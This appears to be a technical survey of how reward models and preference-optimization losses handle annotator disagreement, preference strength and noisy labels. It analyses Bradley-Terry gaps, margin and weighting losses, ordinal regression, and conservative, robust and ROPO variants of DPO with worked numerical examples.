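When two responses have equal means and their difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of annotators will call a tie. With a standard deviation of 3, it predicts 13% ties and 31% significant preferences on each side. A Bradley-Terry model would give a gap of zero in both cases.

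During training, the model also allows the two rewards to be correlated, because someone who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other. Low values of |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(s_A + s_B), with λ tuned on separate data, are treated as a sign that annotators disagree about a pair. This score detects contested pairs with an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and the model predicts individual votes about as accurately as the merged-label Bradley-Terry models. An earlier version of the idea, which ignored ties and preference strength and treated the rewards as independent, reached 0.549 and 0.573 but was much worse at predicting votes.

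For HelpSteer2 they also trained a five-class model, which predicts what share of annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5. The response with the higher expected score wins, and a response counts as divisive if the model puts substantial probability on both 1 and 5. The model can represent a response that half the annotators love and half hate, whereas a normal distribution would put most of its weight in the middle. The model's AUROC is 0.648, the best in the study, which means that given one contested and one uncontested pair, it would identify the contested one only about 65% of the time.

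This model was used to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests that relies on an AI judge. In 21 of them, some models complied while others refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time. So a weak detector can still help pick out the extreme cases.

A more flexible design has not clearly done better. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) generates many possible scores for a response by gradually turning random noise into rewards, which allows any shape of distribution. On the repeated HelpSteer2 ratings, the generated helpfulness scores fell into separate clusters for 37.6% of the responses whose human ratings lay within one point of each other. This rose to 55.5% when the ratings differed by two points or more, and to 63.2% when people gave both low and high ratings. Using clusters as a yes-or-no test for a two-point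 difference would therefore produce many false alarms and an AUROC of about 0.59. This is in the same range as Zhang and colleagues' models, though on single responses instead of pairs.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead train a small set of reward models that disagree, so that the share of models scoring response A above response B matches the share of annotators who prefer A. They prove that the number of models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the allowed mean squared error in the shares. However, the models do not correspond to real groups of people, because infinitely many mixtures of annotators produce the same vote shares.

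The meaning of a predicted variance depends on the labels the model was trained on. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider anonymous votes where everyone must choose A or B. An even split could mean that annotators choose inconsistently, that there are two fixed camps, or that everyone sees a tie and picks at random. They prove that such votes reveal only the average direction of preference. Adding a tie button reveals the ties, but separating camps from inconsistency requires the same annotators to judge the same pair again, as in the earlier example. If we code the choices as +1 and −1, the rate at which two people disagree, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves, is half the variance between annotators' average answers. MultiPref offers a tie button but no repeat judgements. Models trained on it can therefore learn to tell a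 tie from a split, but not whether annotators would give the same answers again.

Binary labels don't determine the scale of the variance, just as they don't determine the choice sharpness κ. Fang and colleagues point out that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number changes no predicted vote. Khorasani and colleagues note that in a similar model where each prompt has its own noise scale, this number can differ from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues' fixed cutoffs for slight and significant preferences help determine the scale, provided people mean the same thing by "slightly better" on every prompt.

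Fang and colleagues add two labels per response, which record whether its quality passes a low and a high threshold. They prove that these labels determine both the mean and the variance. In their experiments, the mean and variance were strongly correlated without the labels and less so with them. With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench rose from 73.2% for an ordinary mean-and-variance model to between 78.4% and 82.1%. But the extra labels came from an external reward model or AI judges, so some of this gain may come from the information they add about which answers are good. A single external score per response also contains no information about how people differ.

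### The distance between two responses

The gap can also depend on something that has little to do with votes. A reward model's last layer computes r = w·h + b, where h is the list of numbers with which the network represents a prompt and response, and w and b are learned. The reward gap d is therefore w·(h_chosen − h_rejected). Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the size of the Bradley-Terry gradient for w is

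(1 − σ(d)) × ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖.

The first factor is the prediction error, which ought to determine how much the model learns from a pair. The second is the distance between the two representations. For the rest of the network, the paper derives an upper bound with the same two factors, assuming the representations change smoothly with the parameters.

Suppose the model gives each of two pairs a gap of zero, but the responses in the second pair are four times as far apart. Training on the second pair then changes w four times as much as training on the first. If h is held fixed, the second pair's gap grows sixteen times as much, because the larger change in w is multiplied by the larger distance. A gap also cannot exceed the length of w times the distance between the responses. The network may represent a correct program and a copy with one fatal bug almost identically, so w would have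 to be very large to give them a big gap.

Xie and colleagues compared pairs with nearly equal reward gaps and found that the gradients still grew with the distance between the two responses' representations. Among RewardBench's categories, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. Their fix, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the running average distance divided by that pair's own distance. In four experiments with models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, it raised average accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 points and accuracy on reasoning by 3 to 8 points. Without the running average, one model's accuracy fell from 73.6% to 67.8%, well below its accuracy with the ordinary loss. Gaps still depend on distance under NormBT, but a step in the last layer raises a pair's gap in proportion to its distance instead of the distance squared.

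These experiments measured gradients and accuracy, so they give only indirect evidence that distance inflates the gaps of a finished reward model. With enough data and training, the gaps should approach the log-odds whatever the distance, but in practice training is short and most pairs have one label. Responses that differ more in content probably differ more in quality too, so the larger gaps between distant responses are probably partly justified.

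Distance between representations might also help explain the gaps on contested pairs. Length and format, the most common causes of disagreement, make two responses look very different. If that puts their representations far apart, contested pairs would get strong updates and large gaps even though people disagree about them. Neither study tests this, but comparing distances in the MultiPref groups would be an easy check.

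### Quality, agreement or artefact

The gap between a trained reward model's scores only partly tracks how much people agree. It is smaller when most people see no difference between the responses, but it barely changes when people see a difference and want opposite things. If a reward model scores one explanation of the blue sky 2.20 above the other, we can't conclude that nine in ten people would choose it, even though the loss is supposed to fit that proportion.

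The contested pairs also make it doubtful that the reward gap tracks quality. If some annotators think A is significantly better and others think B is, their opinions partly cancel, so the average difference in quality should usually be smaller than on a pair where nobody dissents. Yet the predicted win rates on MultiPref are slightly higher for the contested pairs. This argument isn't decisive, because the agreed preferences may have been mostly slight. None of these experiments compares the size of the reward gap with a separate measure of quality, such as the preference-strength labels that NVIDIA later added to HelpSteer2.

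There is good evidence that distance influences training, but nobody has yet shown how much of a trained model's reward gap it accounts for. My best guess is that the gap largely reflects how visibly two responses differ in ways that usually win votes.

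## Losses that build in a margin for preference strength

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss treats every comparison the same, even when annotators have recorded how strongly they prefer the chosen response. Some developers have therefore tried including preference strength in the loss.

### Inside the logistic function or outside it

Meta did this for its open chat model, *Llama 2* (2023). Its annotators marked each winner as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta gave each mark a margin m and trained the reward model on

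loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m).

One version used margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. With m = 3, a pair with a reward gap of 3 has the same loss as a pair with equal rewards and no margin, so training keeps widening the gap. Accuracy rose on pairs with a clear winner, and rose further with a larger margin. The margin also pushed the scores towards two extremes. Meta later dropped the margin because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the improvements diminished as the preference data grew.

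Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the margin outside the function, where it acts as a weight:

loss = −m log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Their m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This amounts to showing the model each "much better" pair three times. For such a pair, the losses are:

| Reward gap | Plain | Margin inside | Weight outside |
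|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| +1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

With the inside margin, the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69, at a gap of +3 and −log σ(−6), or 6.00, at a gap of −3. The outside weight triples the plain loss in both cases.

Wang and colleagues worry about the loss of 2.13 because the model has already ordered that pair correctly. They suggest that such a high loss could move the model away from correct predictions. Training on that pair can't reverse its order, since the gradient always widens the gap, but it may make the model worse on other pairs. At a gap of +3, the gradient with respect to the gap has a magnitude of 0.50 with the margin inside and 0.14 with the weight outside. At −3, the magnitudes are 1.00 and 2.86. The inside margin therefore devotes more of the training to pairs the model already gets right, and less to its mistakes,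 than the outside weight does.

The two losses also come to rest at different gaps. Suppose a share p of annotators choose A, and everyone states the same strength. The outside weight then multiplies both sides of the vote and cancels, so the resting gap is still the log-odds of p. A nine-to-one split gets 2.20 whether people call the winner slightly or much better. With the margin inside, the gap d comes to rest where

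p σ(m − d) = (1 − p) σ(m + d).

For a nine-to-one split, the gap is 3.10 if everyone says "slightly better" and 5.08 if everyone says "much better". With the inside margin, the gap reflects both stated strength and agreement but doesn't separate them. A six-to-four split between people with strong preferences gets a gap of 2.32, close to what the plain loss gives a nine-to-one split.

The losses differ most when a minority cares more than the majority. Suppose two thirds of annotators call A slightly better and one third call B much better. The plain loss gives A a lead of 0.69. With the weight outside, B's votes count three times as much, and B leads by 0.41. With the margin inside, A's lead grows to 1.03. However large the margin, the gradient of one label's loss with respect to the gap can't exceed 1 in size, so the minority's stronger preference can't make up for its smaller numbers.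 Weighting can correct some cases where the majority vote and the average preference favor different responses, but only if the dataset keeps each annotator's label.

### Comparisons on the same data

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with all three losses on the same 6,766 pairs. They did this once from the language model itself, and once from a regression model that they had first trained to predict annotators' helpfulness ratings of single responses. Accuracy on RewardBench was:

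| Starting point | Plain | Margin inside | Weight outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 91.5% | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Regression model | 92.7% | 93.0% | 93.7% |

The regression model scored 93.0% before this further training, so only the weighted loss improved on it. An accuracy of 92% on RewardBench's 2,985 tasks has a standard error of about half a point, and the experimenters used RewardBench scores to pick which checkpoint to report. A lead of 1.2 points is therefore suggestive at best. There were also large differences within the equal totals of 91.5%, as the inside margin gained 4.1 points on safety and lost 3.1 on reasoning.

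These differences nearly disappeared when Wang and colleagues built the same three losses into DPO. On Arena-Hard, a test in which an AI judge compares answers to difficult prompts, the policies scored 52.8 with the plain loss, 52.6 with the margin inside and 52.9 with the weight outside. The 95% confidence intervals extend more than two points in either direction.

Later results have not settled which form is better. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three smaller models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on each of two datasets. The outside weight beat the inside margin in five of the six settings on RewardBench, but in only two on RM-Bench. On RewardBench, the inside margin led by 4.5 points with one base model, while the outside weight led by 5.1 points with another trained on the same data. Because results vary this much between base models, the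 2024 lead of 1.2 points is hard to interpret.

### What the strength label records

All these methods assume that the strength label measures how much better one response is. For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA asked three to five annotators to judge each pair. Each annotator had to choose the better response and rate it slightly better, better or much better, unless neither response was valid.

The instructions already make the strength rating depend partly on agreement. Annotators should choose "slightly better" if the difference is minor "or a matter of personal preference", so an annotator who loves one of two poems but expects other people to love the second should report a slight preference. They should choose "much better" if one answer is correct and the other isn't, whether the mistake is a wrong drug dose or a wrong date in a trivia answer. Llama 2's lowest category has a similar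 problem, because it covers both negligible differences and cases where the annotator is unsure.

Wang and colleagues then combine the answers. They take the three that lie closest together, average them and round to the nearest whole number. They drop the 10% of tasks in which even those three answers span more than two points. Of the rest, they drop the 22% whose rounded average is zero. Here is what the rule does to some possible sets of answers, with positive numbers for A and negative ones for B:

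| Answers | Three closest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 2 | 3, 3, 2 | label 3 |
| 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1 | label 2 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | label 2 |
| 1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, −1 | dropped, average rounds to 0 |
| 3, 2, −1 | 3, 2, −1 | dropped, too spread out |
| 3, 3, 3, −3, −3 | 3, 3, 3 | label 3 |

A label of 3 requires at least two people to choose the top category and the third to choose at least the next one down. If the third person instead calls the difference slight, the label falls to 2, the same as for a pair that all three call simply better. A lower label can therefore mean a smaller difference or less agreement about its size.

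The rule also removes nearly all visible disagreement about the winner. Three answers with mixed signs can stay within two points of each other only if each is 1 or −1, and their average then rounds to zero. So in any surviving pair with three or more answers, the three closest all favor the same response. The rule therefore drops most contested pairs instead of giving them a small margin.

The last row shows an exception. If three annotators call A much better and two call B much better, the rule discards the two votes for B as outliers and gives the pair the highest possible strength. The training loss then counts the three-to-two split as three wins for A.

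Wang and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is unrelated to the choice sharpness κ. Their version gives large disagreements more weight than small ones. Agreement starts at 0.489, rises to 0.843 after they select the closest answers and drop the widely spread tasks, and reaches 0.878 after they drop the zeros. Much of this rise, which they take as a sign of reliable data, comes from the selection itself, since picking the three closest of five random answers would also raise agreement among the answers that remain.

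The filtering helps on RewardBench. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.7% when Wang and colleagues kept the pairs with widely spread judgements, and to 92.3% when they also averaged all the annotators instead of the closest three. But RewardBench has one accepted winner for each pair, so it favours models trained on pairs where people agree. These results don't show that the discarded judgements were mistakes.

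Some evidence also suggests that the labels track quality. Before comparing two responses, the same annotators rated each one separately for helpfulness. The strength label has a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between those ratings, and 93% of the strongest preferences go with a difference of three or four points on a five-point scale. The comparison also adds detail, since 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings still had a consistent winner. These results suggest that annotators use the scale sensibly, but both measures come from the same people in the same sitting, so the same mistakes can affect both.

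### Where later margins come from

Later methods mostly keep the margin inside the logistic function and change its source. What it encodes depends on that source.

#### Stated strength and scores

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) adapts DPO to use scores. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the margin, which the method calls an offset, as

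m = α f(score_chosen − score_rejected),

where f is an increasing function and α sets the offset's size. DPO then subtracts m from the implicit reward gap. If f leaves the difference unchanged and α is 0.5, a summary that people scored 6 gets an offset of 2 against one they scored 2. With the KL penalty β at 0.1, reaching an implicit gap of 2 means multiplying the odds of the better summary over the worse one by e²⁰, or about 500 million, compared with the reference policy. That is less extreme than it sounds because the change is spread over every token of both summaries.

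In an experiment with human scores for summaries, models trained with the method beat human-written summaries more often than models trained with plain DPO did, on average across sampling temperatures. Human scores at least come from judgements of quality, but the scores can also come from a reward model. If that model learned from votes with a Bradley-Terry loss, the offset is another log-odds.

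Stated strengths must still be converted into numbers. Khorasani and colleagues (2026) use equally spaced margins of 1, 2, 3 and so on by default, with a coefficient to scale them. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) instead uses judgements about the preferences themselves.

#### Estimated agreement

In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) deliberately based the margin on agreement. They asked Llama-3-70B to judge each training pair ten times. The margin is 1 if all ten judgements match, 0.8 if they split nine to one and 0 if they split evenly. They describe this as a measure of how strong the group's preference is, so a group in which all ten people barely prefer A counts as having the strongest possible preference.

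The reward model's test set had 150 pairs. Three people estimated how many out of ten others would prefer each response, and the score was the correlation between the model's predictions and those estimates. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the 106 prompts with several acceptable answers and stayed at 0.80 for the 44 with a single correct answer. The gains were larger on two datasets the model had not been trained on, where the overall correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

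This is useful if the aim is to predict votes, though the samples are small and the ten judgements are randomly sampled answers from one language model, not the views of ten people. The margin can also make the reward gap too large. If real labels split nine to one and the margin is 0.8, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.91, which predicts a win rate of 95% instead of 90%. In either case, the method does not measure how much better a response is.

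#### The model's own gap

Other methods need neither scores nor extra votes. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) adjusts the margin according to the reward model's confidence, to avoid the cost of human annotation. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025), Sun, Wu and colleagues apply a similar idea to DPO and related methods. They give a pair a larger margin when the policy already has a larger implicit reward gap for it, and add a penalty to keep the margins from becoming too unequal. They report an average improvement of 4.4% over other methods on standard tests of chat models.

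This is circular as a measure of strength, because the model's gap sets the size of the gap that the loss then requires, which reinforces whatever produced the first gap. Sun and colleagues treat a small gap as a sign of an ambiguous pair whose label deserves less trust. But the reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested had gaps about as large on contested pairs as on agreed ones. If DPO's implicit gaps behave the same way, this method would put large margins on many contested pairs. The reported gains don't show whether this happens, because the experimenters used an existing reward model to choose the best and worst of five responses, so no people voted on the pairs.

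Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, use a different signal from the same network. They train reward models for role-playing, which means speaking as a particular character. Their Act-Adaptive Margin is the log-probability that the reward model's text-generating part assigns to the chosen response, minus the log-probability of the rejected one. An extra training term keeps the network good at generating role-play. The idea is that a network that can generate good role-play can also judge the quality of other role-play responses.

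The margin and the extra term together raised agreement with human labels from 56.5% to 68.6% for knowledge of the character, and from 55.1% to 66.4% for attractiveness. The margin alone reached 65.0% and 61.5%, so it accounts for much of the gain. These gains started from a low baseline, since the plain loss barely beat chance on unfamiliar characters. However, a response can be probable because it is short or conventionally phrased. The formula as written sums log-probabilities over tokens, so a short winner paired with a long loser tends to get a large margin regardless of their quality.

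Even plain DPO has a margin, though annotators don't set it. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss compares the policy's log-probability lead for the chosen response with the reference policy's lead, which acts as a margin and can be negative. Suppose the chosen response trails the rejected one by 30 in log-probability under the reference policy. With β at 0.1, fitting a nine-to-one split in its favor improves its position by 22, so it still trails by 8 even though the loss for that pair is at its minimum. The margin reflects the probabilities the reference model assigns, not how strongly anyone prefers the response.

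### Learning the cutoffs

Afsharrad and colleagues object that nobody has a principled way to pick these numbers, for example to decide whether "much better" should count twice or three times as much as "slightly better". They instead use ordinal regression, a statistical method for categories that have an order but no known spacing.

As in Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-variance model, the label depends on where an annotator's noisy impression of the reward gap falls among a set of cutoffs. But here the noise is logistic and has a fixed spread, and training learns the cutoffs together with the rewards. Suppose the cutoffs are 0.5, 2 and 4, with matching negative ones for B. If A leads by 2, the model predicts these labels:

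| Label | Predicted share |
|---|---|
| A much better | 12% |
| A better | 38% |
| A slightly better | 32% |
| About equal | 11% |
| B better by any amount | 8% |

Unlike the inside margin and the outside weight, this model can limit the gap for a slight preference even when everyone agrees on the winner. If everyone calls A slightly better, the most likely gap is 1.25, halfway between the first two cutoffs. A larger gap would make "better" too probable. If everyone calls A much better, the gap can keep growing. An inside margin sets a target minimum for the gap but no maximum, so both gaps would keep growing under that loss. Ordinal regression could therefore separate the spelling correction from the medical one, even though everyone agrees on the winner in both pairs, if annotators call the first preference slight and the second large.

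The model still assigns each pair only one number, the reward gap. If half the annotators call A much better and half call B much better, the best-fitting gap is zero. With the cutoffs above, the model predicts that only 1.8% of annotators will choose each extreme, when the true share is 50%. It can't represent this split because the spread of the noise is fixed.

The absolute size of the gaps is also partly a convention. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair falls between the right cutoffs, multiplying all the rewards and cutoffs by a number greater than 1 lowers the loss. They add a penalty on large cutoffs to stop this growth. A gap of 3 then means "better" only because it lies between cutoffs of 2 and 4, and a different penalty could change all three numbers.

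Ordinal regression with matching cutoffs on both sides had the highest average accuracy in three of the six settings on RewardBench and four of the six on RM-Bench. Its average across the RewardBench settings was 78.5%, compared with 76.8% for the outside weight and 75.4% for the inside margin. When the cutoffs for A and B could differ, its average fell to 75.1%, so learning the cutoffs doesn't guarantee better accuracy than choosing them by hand.

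*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) assigns ordered categories to each response rather than to the pair. The model predicts a probability for every possible rating, and the chosen response wins if a rating drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the other response's distribution. With 32 billion parameters, the model averaged 74.2% over four benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o.

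Like Zhang and colleagues' five-class model, this one can represent disagreement with two peaks in its ratings. But the paper shows that training on winners and losers pushes the chosen response's ratings towards the top of the scale and the rejected one's towards the bottom. One label per pair doesn't indicate which responses should have two peaks. A variant adds labels marking responses as good, normal or bad, which gives the ratings a meaning beyond winning and losing. With these labels, the 32-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell from 74.2% to 73.9%.

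### What a gain in accuracy can show

RewardBench counts a pair as correct if the reward model gives the better response a higher reward, regardless of the size of the gap. A model would get both pairs right even if its reward gap were 5 when the worse response contains a typo and 0.1 when it recommends a dangerous drug dose. If strength labels raise accuracy, they have helped the model order responses, but the gain doesn't show that the sizes of its reward gaps better match differences in quality.

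Strength labels could even improve the ordering because they carry information about agreement. Wang and colleagues suggest that their weighted loss resists annotation errors because people make more mistakes when the preference is slight. Their data fit this explanation, since annotators called the second response slightly better in 18.5% of tasks and the first in 14.8%, which accounts for most of the overall lean towards the second response. If slight preferences are less reliable, giving them less weight would help even if stated strength were unrelated to quality. A simple way to check would be to weight the same pairs by agreement alone and compare the results.

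Afsharrad and colleagues tested how much accuracy depends on exact preference strengths by moving labels one level, as if annotators had misunderstood the scale. Even when they moved every label, average RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. They credit the learned cutoffs, which can absorb a consistent shift. That may be right, but the result also means that RewardBench is barely sensitive to changes in the strength labels.

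They also report that the ordinal model makes fewer and much smaller mistakes. It ranks 282 RewardBench pairs wrongly, compared with 433 for a plain Bradley-Terry model, and the wrong response leads by 0.50 on average in those pairs, compared with 3.83 for the plain model. But the penalty on the cutoffs holds down all of the ordinal model's rewards, while the plain model's can grow freely. The same lead may therefore be small for one model and large for the other, so the sizes would be comparable only after dividing by each model's typical reward gap.

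Predicting the strength labels of new pairs is a more relevant test. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, the ordinal model predicted the exact label 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time. For comparison, Afsharrad and colleagues froze models trained with the older losses and fitted cutoffs to their reward gaps. The best of these came within one level 49% of the time.

That comparison probably exaggerates the advantage. In Wang and colleagues' data, about 22% of pairs are labeled zero and another 33% have a slight preference. If the test pairs have a similar mix, always answering "about equal" would come within one level 55% of the time, more often than any of the older losses did. The older losses probably did worse because their cutoffs were fitted to gaps on the training pairs, which the frozen models had already seen over several passes. The inside margin came within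 one level on 78% of those pairs and 49% of new ones. Fitting the cutoffs to fresh pairs might have extracted more information about strength from the same gaps.

Still, 73% is well above 55%, so the ordinal model has learned something about the preference strengths that annotators state. This is better evidence than a higher RewardBench score, but it relies on labels that combine quality, taste and agreement. Separating these requires a measure of strength from another source, such as the response times that Kaufmann and colleagues use or the amounts people would pay for an improvement.

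## Losses that smooth or soften the labels

Margins add information about the strength of a preference without changing its label. Other losses change the label itself, because annotators sometimes misread a response or click the wrong button, and the plain loss fits these mistakes too. Two common corrections assume that every label has the same small chance ε of being wrong, but one widens the reward gap and the other narrows it.

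### One error rate for every pair

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, adds label smoothing to DPO. If an annotator chose A and the implicit reward gap is d, the loss is

−(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d).

With ε = 0.1, each vote for A counts as nine tenths of a vote for A and one tenth of a vote for B. If A's recorded win rate is p, the average loss is lowest where

σ(d) = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε.

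When everyone chooses A, the right-hand side is 1 − ε, so the gap stops growing at log((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.20 for ε = 0.1. This limit is useful when most pairs have a single label, because the plain loss would keep widening the gap on each of them.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that smoothing biases the loss. They wanted a loss whose average over randomly flipped labels equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. Their robust DPO subtracts the opposite term instead of adding it:

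[−(1 − ε) log σ(d) + ε log σ(−d)] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaging over the votes again gives

σ(d) = (p − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

This formula undoes the effect of random label flips. If the true win rate is 0.9 and 10% of labels are flipped, the recorded win rate is 0.82, and the formula recovers (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.9. Conservative DPO would instead smooth 0.82 down to about 0.76, which has the same effect as flipping another 10% of the labels.

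With ε = 0.1, the three losses come to rest at these gaps:

| Recorded win rate | Plain | Conservative | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 1.10 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.05 | 1.95 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.52 | no limit |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | no limit |

At a win rate of 0.9, the robust formula requires σ(d) = 1, which is impossible at any finite gap. The assumed labeling mistakes would produce exactly the 10% of votes that went to B, so none of those votes count as real disagreement. Above 0.9, the loss keeps falling without limit as the gap grows. This includes every pair with a single label, because its recorded win rate is 1. On such a pair, the size of the gradient with respect to the gap never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.125. Under conservative DPO, the gradient reaches zero at a gap of 2.20, and training reduces any larger gap.

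### Mistakes and dissenting votes

Suppose annotators choose response A over response B nine times in ten on both a factual question and a request for a poem. Everyone prefers A on the factual question, so the votes for B are mistakes, while every vote on the poem reflects the annotator's real preference. Robust DPO with ε = 0.1 cancels the votes for B on both, which is correct for the factual question but removes a real minority preference on the poem. Conservative DPO with the same ε gives both pairs a gap of 1.52, which is too small for either. Because the recorded votes are identical, any single ε gives both pairs the same gap and can't be right for both.

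Whether a vote for B is an error depends on what the win rate means. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats it as the share of a whole population that prefers a response, and each label as a random draw from that population. On this reading, the votes for B on the poem accurately reflect the tenth of the population that prefers B.

Robust DPO can preserve a minority if ε matches the true rate of slips, but developers rarely know that rate. Chowdhury and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 on a dialogue dataset, and 0.1 gave the best accuracy on held-out comparisons. Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward, so developers can't tell whether the dissenting votes were slips by tuning ε for accuracy.

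*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about annotators' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping disagreements that follow group lines. On synthetic data with systematic disagreement, the method recovered the true labels better than traditional ways of combining votes. It can't be used on most preference datasets because they have only one anonymous label per pair.

Neither DPO variant adds information about preference strength, because both only convert the win rate into a different gap. If 99% of annotators reject both a spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, the two corrections still get equal gaps. Both variants also still favor the majority's response when the minority cares more. In the earlier example of a mild majority and a strong minority, the wrong response leads by 0.69 under the plain loss, 0.55 under conservative DPO and 0.89 under robust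 DPO.

### What experiments with flipped labels test

To test their loss, robust DPO, Chowdhury and colleagues had a GPT-2 model continue the openings of film reviews. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, and they kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. They flipped 40% of the labels at random and trained on 10,000 pairs. After 1,000 steps on the flipped labels, robust DPO had an average reward of 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels. On the flipped labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83.

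The resting gaps help explain this order. On a pair where the classifier always favors A, flipping 40% of the labels leaves a recorded win rate of 0.6 and a gap of 0.41 under the plain loss. Conservative DPO with ε = 0.4 shrinks that gap to 0.08, so the policy needs to change very little to reach it. Smoothing did help when they trained a separate reward model and then optimized a policy with PPO. The average reward was 0.78 with the plain loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the robust version.

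They also trained on Anthropic's dialogue data without adding flips. With a 7-billion-parameter model and ε = 0.1, the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses improved over the starting model by 51% for robust DPO, 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for conservative DPO. This test is more realistic, but a higher win rate doesn't show that the loss corrected mistakes. Robust DPO also trains the model toward larger gaps, which could help on their own.

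Random flips are a poor substitute for contested pairs. In the film experiment, every flipped label is wrong by construction, so restoring the classifier's choice is always an improvement. On a contested pair, restoring the majority's choice overrules people who really did prefer the other response. Random flips are also unrelated to the content of the responses, so they tend to cancel out over many similar pairs, while disagreements about length, format or refusals don't cancel out because they depend on that content.

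*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) reports simulations in which the true reward is a weighted sum of features. The angle between the true and estimated weights measures whether the model gives each feature the right relative importance. This angle error was about 0.15 with correct labels. For DPO, random label flips raised it to 0.38, and flips tied to an irrelevant feature raised it to 0.59. Robust DPO had nearly the same angle errors as DPO in both cases. It can restore the overall size of the reward gaps, but enlarging them doesn't help if the label errors have taught the model to reward the wrong feature. The best method in the comparison only reduced the 0.59 error to 0.57.

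Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, explain when a model can tolerate random label errors without any correction. They study a broad family of losses that includes DPO, after a limited number of training steps. If the model represents examples with opposite preferred answers as two tight, well-separated clusters, the share of new pairs it orders wrongly stays near zero until the flip rate ε approaches one half. With looser clusters, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², ignoring logarithmic factors, so raising the flip rate from 0 to 40% multiplies that number by at least 25.

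Im and Li checked this by training Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's datasets about particular behaviors, with flip rates from 0 to 50%. For "willingness to make acausal trades", the two clusters' centers were 18.3 apart, and accuracy held up well as flips increased. For "desire to remove safety precautions", they were 5.1 apart, and accuracy fell sooner. Im and Li found similar patterns with a noise model in which annotators err more often on close pairs.

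These results concern only which response gets the higher reward. Under the plain loss, the reward gap for a pair that everyone decides the same way grows without limit, but it settles at 0.85 if 30% of the labels are flipped. The model can therefore order every pair correctly while the size of its gaps reflects the error rate.

### Correcting individual labels

A single ε treats every pair alike, so later methods try to identify the wrong labels. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, add a term to the DPO loss equal to σ(−d), the predicted probability that the recorded choice would go the other way. Averaged over the votes, this term is

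pσ(−d) + (1 − p)σ(d),

which keeps falling as d grows whenever p is above one half. Random flips at a rate below one half don't change which response has the majority, so they don't change the solution. But the solution is also the same for a majority of 51% as for one of 99%.

Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss, partly because its softer probabilities could help avoid discrimination against minorities. In their main experiments, they give the new term 14 times the weight of the DPO loss. With this weighting, the combined loss for a six-to-four split is lowest at a gap of 2.04, close to the gap the plain loss gives for a nine-to-one split.

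ROPO also discards the 20% of pairs with the largest losses and generates new responses to replace some of the lost information. In a summarization test with Llama-2-7B, its win rate against the reference summaries was 78.8% on the original labels and 79.2% with 40% of them flipped. DPO fell from 56.8% to 35.2%, and robust DPO from 54.8% to 46.0%. However, a sincere vote against the majority on a contested pair also produces a large loss, so the filter is likely to remove dissent along with mistakes.

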